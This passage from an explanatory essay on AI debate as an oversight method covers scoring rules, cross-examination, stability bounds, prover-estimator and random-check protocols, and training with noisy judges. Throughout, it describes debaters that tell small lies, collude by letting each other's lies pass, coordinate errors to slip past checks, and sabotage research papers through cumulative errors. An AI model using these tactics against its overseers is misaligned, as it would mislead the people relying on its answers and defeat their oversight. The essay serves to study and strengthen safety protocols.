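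The larger penalty removes this temptation, but it also means the game is no longer zero-sum. In the essay's example, one model suggests spending $100 on a kitten. The other replies that the owner may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for colleagues. The first model then answers that a friend could take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. Each model has refuted the other once and scores −1 in total, whereas both would have scored 0 if neither had objected. Demski compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if neither attacks.

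Vojtěch Kovařík, whose argument the essay quotes, expects departures from zero-sum scoring to discourage useful objections. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater would point it out if confusing the judge led to a draw, but not if it made both debaters lose.

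Giving Bob a bonus from outside the game would encourage more objections but could reward a different kind of collusion. If exposing a lie earned Bob 2 points and lost Alice 1, two debaters who took turns planting and exposing small lies would both gain points overall.

One advantage of Demski's scheme is that the developer can punish lies directly, because a debater with nothing honest to add can concede. In an ordinary debate between two different answers, at least one debater has to defend an inferior answer, and might have nothing left to say if the developer penalised every lie found by other means. But honest debaters in Demski's scheme will concede almost immediately, so they get little practice in refuting lies. Debaters who have learned to let each other's lies pass will also concede early, so short debates don't show whether the debaters are honest.

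Scoring can also penalise exaggerated confidence even when nobody objects. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the judge simply picks the better prediction, a debater who states 99.99% beats an honest one 98% of the time. They propose a proper scoring rule instead, under which a debater gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. With a logarithmic rule, the honest debater scores about 0.086 more on average than one who states 99.99%, but only 0.0008 more than one who states 98.5%, a lead over a hundred times smaller. Close to the truth, the penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the exaggeration, so even a correct scoring rule gives a debater little incentive to avoid a small lie.

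### Cross-examination

Some small lies go unrefuted because a debater can change what they mean when challenged. If Bob disputes "about 5 points", Alice can say that "about 5" includes 4. But if she has also argued that tutoring beats a reading scheme that raised scores by 4.5 points, that argument only works if the figure is above 4.5. She can defend whichever claim Bob attacks by choosing the meaning that supports it, and Bob has to use space to explain the switch to the judge.

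Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. Bob questions a copy of Alice saved when she made the statement, so its answers can't be tailored to his later attack. He asks whether "about 5" includes 4. If the copy answers yes, he attacks the comparison with the reading scheme, and if it answers no, he attacks the figure. If different copies give different answers, he shows the contradiction to the judge. The judge reads only the answers Bob chooses to quote, so a long interrogation takes little of its attention.

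In theory, cross-examination lets perfect debaters settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples. But the rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer it likes. If an honest Alice words her answer badly 5% of the time, Bob will get at least one bad answer in 40% of these interrogations, so cross-examination also makes false objections easier to raise.

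Dishonest debaters may also find ways around having their copies questioned. They could answer evasively, or try to give answers that match across their own copies but that their opponent, who is also a copy, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They think such a game has no equilibrium and might make training unstable. Questioning a copy also doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the copy doesn't know where the flaw is either.

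## How undetected small errors add up to a false conclusion

Some small lies will survive a debate because Bob doesn't object to them or the judge doesn't recognise them. How much harm they do depends on what Alice concludes from them. Suppose she says tutoring raised scores by an average of 5 points, when the true figure is 4, and recommends it over a reading scheme. Her recommendation is still right if the reading scheme raised scores by 2 points, but if it raised them by 4.5, her exaggeration reverses the ranking and the user picks the worse programme.

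Longer arguments rest on many statements, any of which may contain an error too small for the judge to notice. Several recent debate protocols therefore test how easily such errors could overturn the conclusion, and some reject arguments that are too fragile.

### Two thirds of the studies, or 50 out of 99

Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most published studies support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies found a benefit from tutoring. If most of the studies actually found no benefit, at least 17 of her 66 reports must be false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has more than a one in four chance of finding a false report.

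If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 studies found a benefit, one false report is enough to reverse the majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has only a 2% chance of finding the false one, and he can't be sure of finding it unless he checks all 50.

| Studies Alice counts as support | False reports needed to reverse the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false report |
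|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

*The last column assumes that Alice's conclusion is false and that she told as few lies as possible.*

Alice can also tell smaller lies when the count is close. She has to misreport 17 studies to invent a two-thirds majority, and some of them probably found clear evidence against her. But she can invent a majority of one by misreporting a single study on the borderline between "a small benefit" and "no clear benefit". That lie is close to 0 in size, and the judge would probably accept it.

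### Stability

Independent errors seldom overturn a clear majority. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies support tutoring, and Alice has a 10% chance of misreading each one. Her mistakes in the two directions partly cancel, and she gets the majority wrong less than once in ten thousand reviews.

A debater who wants to mislead can coordinate its errors. It could misreport 17 randomly chosen supporting studies in 39% of its reviews and report everything correctly in the rest. It would then misreport any given supporting study only 10% of the time, but the conclusion would be wrong 39% of the time. If the true count were 50 out of 99, the debater could misreport one randomly chosen supporting study in every review. It would then misreport any given supporting study 2% of the time, and the conclusion would always be wrong.

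*Stability* is the property that small errors in an argument's supporting claims cannot overturn its conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a number ρ (rho). A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are coordinated. If the conclusion depends on what the majority of claims support, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of them support it and 50 when 50 out of 99 do. If the conclusion requires all of n claims to be true, ρ is n.

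This definition comes from a July 2026 revision. The first preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities (how likely a claim is once something else is known), which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition uses each claim's overall probability, which can be very different from its conditional probability. In the example with 50 studies, each report has only a 2% chance of being wrong overall, but it is certain to be wrong if the other 49 are right.

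Errors can grow at every level of an argument. If there are three levels and each can multiply the error rate by 4 (ρ = 4), an error rate of ε at the bottom can become 64ε at the top. To keep the conclusion wrong at most 5% of the time, the statements at the bottom must be wrong at most about 0.08% of the time. A deep argument therefore needs very accurate statements at the bottom, even when each step is fairly stable.

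### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show where he is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
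2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the smaller claims.
4. A computer draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
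5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the last level, the judge answers the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose exactly one of the ten parts of Alice's argument is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, he is wrong by about 1 point at the next level. Alice can't find a large mistake in his probabilities, so she gains very little. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false part and would usually have failed.

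An honest Alice can gain from Bob's mistakes if her argument is stable. Suppose ρ is 4, the argument has three levels, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of 20%, which is 80 percentage points too low. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 20 points about one of the smaller claims, and Alice picks that one. He then has to be wrong by at least 5 points at the next level and 1.25 points at the last, where the judge's answer reveals the error. The stakes grow fourfold at each level, so Bob loses 0.0125 for this final error, which is more than the roughly 0.003 he gained by disagreeing with Alice at the start.

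With 50 studies out of 99, Bob could be wrong by 80 points about the majority but by only 1.6 points about each study. Even though Alice was right, she could then show only a very small error in any one study.

Random errors by the judge could also undo the incentive in the stable case. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, it accepts the last claim only 95% of the time. An honest Alice who says that Bob's 98.75% is too low then loses 0.0375 on average. The theorem rules out random errors by modelling human judgment as an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question.

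### What the protocol guarantees on average

By the main theorem, if Alice knows the answers and honestly presents stable arguments, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ per debate against any opponent, where d is the number of levels. If she answers some questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she gets right, plus a small error term. He needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more if she splits each claim into only a few parts.

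Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from this that Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly once training comes close enough to an equilibrium in which Bob adapts to her strategy. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debate may still reward the wrong side on a particular question.

The conditions for guaranteeing 95% correct answers are strict. For ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns about 0.004 per debate, and training must leave each debater with less than 0.00004 to gain from changing strategy. Alice must also know the answers to all the smaller claims, and her arguments must be stable, with each of these two conditions holding for all but about 0.004% of questions. These conditions are sufficient, so the protocol might also work well under weaker ones, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

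The proven limit on Bob's computation also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Alice would therefore have to divide the 99 studies into small groups, which can make her argument less stable. For instance, if she states an exact count for each group, an error in any count makes the total wrong.

### Checking one claim at random

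Li and colleagues' protocol is simpler and builds on the random check in the example of the 99 studies. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random. Alice then defends that claim in the same way. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

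Bob measures the argument's sensitivity by its *fractional block sensitivity*. He gives each smaller claim a weight of zero or more. Every group of claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the claims that meets this condition, and it equals ρ as defined above. Bob rejects the argument if this value is above a limit fixed in advance.

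If 66 of 99 studies are reported to support the conclusion, reversing the majority takes 17 false reports, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. (If exactly two thirds of the studies support the conclusion, the total approaches 4 as the number of studies grows.) He then picks a study with probability proportional to its weight. Any set of lies that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, so if there is such a set, he finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

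The weights need not be equal. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the database Alice took the studies from is genuine. If that claim is false, it alone could overturn the conclusion, so Bob gives it a weight of 1. The total weight rises to about 4.9, so he picks the database about 20% of the time and each study about 1% of the time.

If the argument has several levels, Bob has to pick a false claim at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. About 293 independent debates give him a 99% chance of catching it at least once, and each debate needs one human judgment. If every claim had 99 parts, a full check would need 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 judgments.

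With a majority of 50 out of 99 at every level, each run would have a 1/125,000 chance of success, and Bob would need about 576,000 runs. The limit on ρ stops Alice from forcing this on him.

Random checks don't help in the example of counting 1,024 pupils by repeated halving. Both half counts have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Bob therefore has the same chance of finding a single error as if he had picked one pupil at random. The halving protocol is much faster because it assumes that Bob knows which half count is false, whereas Li and colleagues only require him to understand how the parts of the argument depend on each other.

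### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the judge asks m questions, the judge's probabilities of accepting a true conclusion and a false one differ by at most m/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the judge must ask at least 63 questions to be right at least 99% of the time. The protocol uses 293 runs, which is less than five times that minimum.

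The proof relies on the judge being able to ask only m questions about the statements at the bottom. No matter how the judge chooses its questions, there is a set of these statements where errors could reverse the conclusion, and the chance that the judge checks any statement in that set is at most m/ρᵈ. A dishonest Alice can place her errors in that set. The bound assumes that all the statements at the bottom are different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

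It also assumes that the judge can learn what people think only by asking them. Classical interactive proof methods do better when the verifier can inspect the computation's code, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that these methods would carry over to human judgment, whose code nobody can read.

Here too, human judgment is assumed to be a fixed oracle, but judge noise would change the number of runs considerably. Suppose the careful judge from the payoff model decides the last claim, upholding 5% of objections to true statements and 95% of objections to blatant lies. An honest Alice would lose about 15 of the 293 runs, so if one loss were enough to reject her, she would almost always be rejected.

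Comparing how often an honest and a dishonest Alice lose would work better, but slowly. An honest Alice would lose 5% of runs and a dishonest one about 6.4%. The rates are close because only one run in 64 reaches a lie, and telling them apart reliably takes more than 4,000 runs. If the false statements at the bottom were of size 0.31, which this judge seldom recognises, the rates would be 5% and 5.14%, and telling them apart would take more than 400,000 runs.

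### Simulations with random steps

Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debaters can settle the result of a long simulation by narrowing their dispute to one step, as they do with the count of pupils. They noted that this works only if the simulation involves no chance.

Suppose a simulation follows a pupil for 100 weeks and gives her an even chance of making progress each week. Alice chooses the random outcomes to suit her conclusion and presents a run in which the pupil makes progress in 70 weeks. Each week is plausible on its own, so Bob has no false step to point to, but a fair simulation would produce 70 or more such weeks in only about four of every 100,000 runs.

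*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a way to prevent her from doing so. At each step, Alice states the probability of progress. Separate copies of Alice and Bob then each supply a number between 0 and 1, so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the pupil makes progress that week. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

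Alice can still misstate a probability slightly, so Bob may dispute it and have the judge check it by sampling, as in the version Holland and colleagues studied. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and says three quarters of people would find one study flawed. If Bob disputes the figure, human raters read the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

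The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can follow it with a realistic amount of computation. The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument, including every step that people would otherwise have checked.

### How many human answers this takes

Tiny errors in the stated probabilities can still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a smoothness condition with a constant K. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability must change by less than K × δ.

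A few small errors barely change an average, but they can change whether a count is odd or even. Suppose Alice records the answers of 1,000 people and has an independent 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong. On average, the share who answered yes will be off by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the conclusion depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, she will get it wrong 43% of the time, which is little better than a guess.

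When the condition holds, the judge accepts a true answer at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Running the debate about 130 times and taking the majority raises the chance of a correct verdict to 99%. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

That number is still very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a more careful analysis might reduce the figure. But halving the tolerance always requires about four times as many answers.

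Close votes require many answers here too. If the question is whether the pupil makes progress in more than half of the 100 weeks, K is about 8 and the judge would need roughly 1.3 billion answers. For a majority of T independent even-chance judgments, K grows in proportion to √T, and at that rate the theorem no longer guarantees less work than checking every step.

Sampling also can't correct an error that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge's answers are wrong for some subset of questions.

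### How many errors a deployment can tolerate

No protocol removes every error, so a developer also has to decide how many are acceptable. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for about twelve hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Debate training is supposed to limit the agent's error rate to ε′, and continued training during deployment is supposed to keep it below a slightly higher limit, ε.

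Such limits are useful only in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next round of training. They assume that it takes at least Z bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome, such as a convincing but false research paper. Since nobody knows where the judge fails, they cautiously treat every error as if a capable saboteur had chosen it. The developer then has to show that the agent is unlikely to make Z errors before the next round of training.

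Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, makes errors in 1% of them, and needs 20 errors in a run to do serious harm. If the errors are independent, it averages 10 per run and reaches 20 in only about 0.3% of runs. But an agent that coordinates its errors could make none in half its runs and 20 in each of the others. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but half of its runs would do serious harm. The limit on errors therefore has to apply to each run, or the developer needs evidence that errors don't cluster.

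Buhl and colleagues add a final check, in which a version of the model debates the finished paper n times and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper had an independent 50% chance of passing each debate, it would pass ten in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if the judge can't recognise the flaw, the paper passes all ten. Repeating the check also rejects more good papers. If a good paper had an independent 5% chance of failing each debate, it would fail at least one of ten 40% of the time.

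The final check may also miss what Buhl and colleagues call "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors". Suppose Alice writes 20 research summaries and rounds every gain from tutoring up by half a point. A judge could reasonably excuse the rounding in any one summary. But if a ministry averages the 20 figures, the average is also half a point too high, which is enough to reverse a close comparison with the reading scheme. Averaging is a very stable way of combining evidence, which limits how much errors grow but doesn't cancel errors that all point the same way.

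Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate errors across runs. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model may favour the same conclusion without communicating, and they suggest looking for suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods. A reviewer who compared all 20 summaries with their sources could notice that the rounding was always upwards, even if no single debate would have shown this.

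They worry less about random errors by the judge, which they expect to cancel out over training. This is plausible for the reward, which is averaged over many debates. But random errors can still do harm within a single argument, as the odd-or-even example shows.

### Correct arguments that the rules reject

The rules that protect the judge from fragile false arguments also reject fragile true ones. If 50 of the 99 studies do support tutoring, an honest Alice who presents the count this way loses Li and colleagues' debate whenever the limit on ρ is below 50. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can deny her claim without making a noticeable mistake about any study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard rejecting fragile true arguments as necessary, because their protocol can't distinguish them from false ones of the same kind.

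They and Li and colleagues also think it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right. This is convincing for the tutoring studies, because a majority of one is weak evidence about whether tutoring works, and another reviewer could easily have classified one study differently.

Alice can often make a more modest claim instead. If she says that between 40 and 60 of the 99 studies found a benefit, and the true number is 50, it takes at least 11 errors to make her claim false. The sensitivity falls from 50 to 9. The modest claim is almost as useful to a user who wants to know whether the evidence is divided.

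Alice may also be able to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, and she needs only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who submits a large change to some software. If the programmer argues line by line that the code works, a single wrong line defeats the argument. If the programmer adds many overlapping tests, the reviewer can doubt any one of them and still accept that the code probably works. Training should favour the argument from tests, since it earns Alice more reward.

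This remedy doesn't suit every task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a contract is sound only when every clause is, then ρ is 200 for a contract with 200 clauses. Mathematical proofs are just as fragile, but a computer can check them, whereas nobody has a comparable checker for the wording of a contract. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues therefore suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

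A stable argument can also mislead if Alice changes what "about 5 points" means from one part to the next. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination punishes such inconsistencies but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope a future protocol can combine the two.

They argue that rejecting fragile arguments makes the system less useful but not less safe, because it gives no answer instead of a false one. The loss of usefulness depends on how many important questions have only fragile arguments. Buhl and colleagues say experiments still have to determine whether stability is a real problem in practice.

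## How judge error affects the speed and direction of training

The guarantees for stable arguments apply only once training is near an equilibrium. Whether training gets there depends on how the judge's rulings change the model. For small lies, that change can be very slow or go in the wrong direction.

### From win rates to behaviour

Suppose Alice writes eight summaries of the tutoring trial during training. She gives the true gain of 4 points in four of them and writes "about 5 points" in the other four. She defends each summary in a separate debate and gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. She wins three debates with the honest summaries but only one with the exaggerated ones.

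Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each reward with the others in its group. It subtracts the average (0.5) and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.5), so each winning summary scores +1 and each losing one −1. Training then makes the winning summaries more likely and the losing ones less so. This reinforces one exaggeration and discourages one honest summary, but honest summaries still become more likely overall because they won more often. If all eight summaries had won, every score would be zero and Alice would have learned nothing.

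Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for the average effect of many such updates:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p² × (1 − p)²

- p is the share of the model's answers to a question that are bad, and dp/dt is how fast that share changes during training.
- η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
- J is the probability that a good answer earns the reward minus the probability that a bad one does. It runs from −1 to 1.
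- σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards when a share p of the answers is bad.

One factor of p(1 − p) reflects how often both kinds of answer are available to compare. The other arises because the model converts internal scores into probabilities, and the same change in score moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Leaving σ aside, the two factors together make correction about 640 times slower when 1% of the answers are bad than when half are.

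The sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns to answer well.
- If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall and drifts at random.
- If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model learns the wrong thing.

The random drift comes from the small number of answers in each group. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift in a small population. The typical size of the random drift shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving it takes groups four times as large.

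When J is positive, training moves the model towards good answers wherever it starts, and a noisier judge only slows this down. Rad and colleagues therefore argue that noise affects how fast the model learns but not the final result. The exception is a model that never gives a good answer, since training then has nothing to reinforce.

### Tests with noisy rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 problems and randomly reversed some of the verdicts on its programs. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run.

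| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs denied a reward | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

*Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.*

The sign of J had the predicted effect. However, the software also gave no reward to programs that exceeded the length limit, which may explain part of the collapse at J = −0.1, since a deteriorating model may write longer programs. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

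The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, and the difference in σ may explain why. When the checker rejects most correct programs and all wrong ones, rewards are rare and vary little, so dividing by σ enlarges each update. At the model's initial accuracy, the equation gives a training speed more than twice as high in this setting as in the one where the checker accepts most wrong programs.

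Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. They trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short programming problems, setting each rate to 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50% and testing all 25 combinations. The model's score, which roughly measures the share of unit tests passed, was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 with accurate rewards. With errors in the rewards, the peak scores ranged from 0.781 to 0.906.

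These figures are less reassuring than they look because each is a run's best result on only 90 problems, and every combination used the same random seed. The sweep also can't show which type of error does more harm. For each group of answers, the researchers decided at random whether to apply false negatives and whether to apply false positives. Applying only one gave every answer the same reward, so the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. Applying both reversed every verdict. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how likely these outcomes are.

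Plesner and colleagues ran their main experiment, in which they reversed all the verdicts on a group together, three to six times per setting. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points lower at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. At 40%, the peak score fell by about 8 points. Errors on individual tests seemed to do more harm than errors on whole groups. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the peak to 0.854, compared with 0.891, but only two runs support the lower figure.

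Both teams drew new errors each time, so a wrong program that earned a reward once had no better chance of earning it again. A judge that consistently accepts small lies would instead reward the same ones repeatedly. Plesner and colleagues came closer to this case when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the tests' results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The peak was much higher, at 0.871, with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment doesn't show how the trained model obtained undeserved rewards from the smaller judge.

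### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows how often the judge makes each type of error, the training software can correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. One, the backward correction, subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

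The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, the correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected answers a weight of −0.8. These weights cancel on average for correct answers, so on balance training discourages wrong ones. Standardising rewards within a group, as GRPO normally does, would undo either correction, so Cai and colleagues apply the corrected values directly.

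A positive J does not guarantee that training will improve the model, as one of their tests showed. They made the checker's error rate depend on how the model formatted its answer to a mathematics problem. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format, 95% of correct answers in a safe format and 55% of correct answers in a risky one. J was therefore 0.75 for the safe format and 0.35 for the risky one. Uncorrected training reduced the average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

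The test doesn't show why uncorrected training failed. The model may have learned more about format than about mathematics, since choosing the safe format raised a correct answer's chance of a reward by 40 percentage points, while being correct raised an answer's chance in the risky format by only 35. The errors were also consistent, so an identical answer to the same problem always received the same verdict. A debate judge could create a similar incentive to favor style if it upheld fewer objections to confidently worded summaries.

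The corrections are much less useful for small lies. The careful judge from the payoff model upholds 5% of objections to true statements and 5.2% of objections to a lie of size 0.05. If Bob objects to everything, and a statement earns the reward when the judge rejects his objection, the backward correction gives Alice about +23 for each rejected objection and −421 for each upheld one. Her reward still averages 1 for the truth and 0 for the lie, but the correction enlarges the random variation by the same factor as the difference between these averages.

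For the forward correction, Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate by having a second model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. In debate, this would mean rechecking statements the judge had ruled false, which would reveal false alarms but none of the small lies the judge had let pass.

### How fast small lies disappear

Rad and colleagues' equation gives every bad answer to a question the same chance of a reward. Nobody has tested it on lies of different sizes, so applying it to them is an inference. Applying it this way also requires reading J as the difference between an honest statement's chance of winning and a lie's. If Bob always objects and the ruling alone decides the reward, that difference is the judge's discrimination, J(s), which is 0.9s² for the careful judge.

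| Lie size | J(s) | Correction time relative to size 1, everything else equal | The same, allowing for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.31 | 0.086 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 100 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.00225 | 400 | 176 |

*The last column compares speeds when half of the statements are lies.*

If training took 1,000 updates to remove a blatant lie, it would take 400,000 to remove a lie of size 0.05, all else being equal. GRPO makes up part of the difference. When the lies are small, the judge accepts nearly all statements, so σ is smaller, and dividing by it enlarges both the updates and the effect of chance rulings. A developer who stopped after several thousand updates would see blatant lies disappear while small ones stayed about as common as before.

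The comparison may even be too favourable, because it compares each lie with the truth, while a model may shrink its exaggerations gradually. The judge upholds objections to a lie of 0.05 only 0.08 percentage points more often than objections to a lie of 0.04. That is about a third of the difference in how often it upholds objections to a lie of 0.05 and to the truth.

Correction also slows when lies take many forms. In a fuller version of the equation, Rad and colleagues multiply the speed by a factor that is 2 for one good answer and one bad one, but 0.2 for ten equally common good answers and ten equally common bad ones. Alice can exaggerate slightly in many ways, such as rounding a figure up, leaving out a range or calling an effect reliable.

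All of this assumes that Bob objects, but in the payoff model with the careful judge, he ignores lies below 0.31. J is then positive for lies above 0.36, zero at 0.36 and negative below it. A single training run could therefore at once remove large lies, leave those near 0.36 to drift and spread smaller ones.

### Differences too small to see

With the noisier judge, when Alice's gain survives a rejected objection, she wins 0.13 percentage points more often by telling a lie of about 0.05 than by being honest. To detect this difference, a developer would have to run n debates with an honest Alice and n with an exaggerating one. Each win rate is near one half, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.71/√n. For 0.0013 to equal two standard errors, n must be about 1.2 million. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. By comparison,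 one of Rad and colleagues' training runs involved about 164,000 answers.

Training can still respond to a difference this small, because updates that favour the more successful habit add up over many debates, while random ones largely cancel. It also pools evidence from different subjects. Suppose Alice has the same habit of rounding up in a thousand subjects, and in each she debates 1,200 summaries with the habit and 1,200 without it. Within one subject, the standard error is about 2 points, roughly sixteen times the difference, so the difference can't be detected. Across all the subjects, there are 1.2 million debates of each kind, which is the number the calculation requires. The same parts of the model probably produce the habit in every subject, so an update from a debate about medicine can also change how she writes about schools. Pooling works less well if the judge favours rounding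 up in some subjects and penalises it in others.

Pooling alone is not a safeguard, because training follows any consistent difference in reward. With the noisier judge, the lie earns 0.13 points more. Training could therefore strengthen the exaggeration even though the developer's tests were far too small to detect its advantage.

### Steady pressures

A judge's small, steady preference doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose Bob objects to everything, and the careful judge's rulings reduce the win rate of a lie of size 0.05 by 0.225 points. If the judge's preference for confident wording adds 0.3 points, the lie wins 0.075 points more often than the truth. Running ten times as many debates multiplies both effects by ten, so the lie stays ahead.

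Plesner and colleagues' experiments suggest that a steady reward can have a large effect even when the main signal is uninformative. When both error rates were 50%, J was zero, yet the model's score still rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.781. Throughout training, answers without a properly marked block of code received a fixed penalty, which the noise never altered. Plesner and colleagues can't fully separate improvements in formatting from improvements in programming. The steady pressure was useful here, but a steady reward for sounding certain would train a model to sound certain just as reliably.

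Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, known as a KL penalty, to keep training stable. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, when J is positive, p settles between zero and its starting value instead of falling to zero. It settles at the point where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance.

With the penalty, training corrects small lies much less than large ones. Suppose the starting model exaggerates in 30% of its summaries, Bob always objects, and the penalty's weight is a tenth of the learning rate. The equation with the penalty then gives a final share of about 7% for lies of size 1 and 29.5% for lies of size 0.05, so training would barely reduce the smaller exaggerations however long it continued. A weaker penalty would allow more correction, but also more movement in the wrong direction wherever J is negative.

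### Forgetting how to object

So far J has stayed fixed during training, but in debate it depends partly on Bob, who is also learning. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that this could cause. Both debaters learn to point out flaws and become honest. With no lies left to expose, they forget how to point out flaws. One then returns to lying and wins until the other learns to object again.

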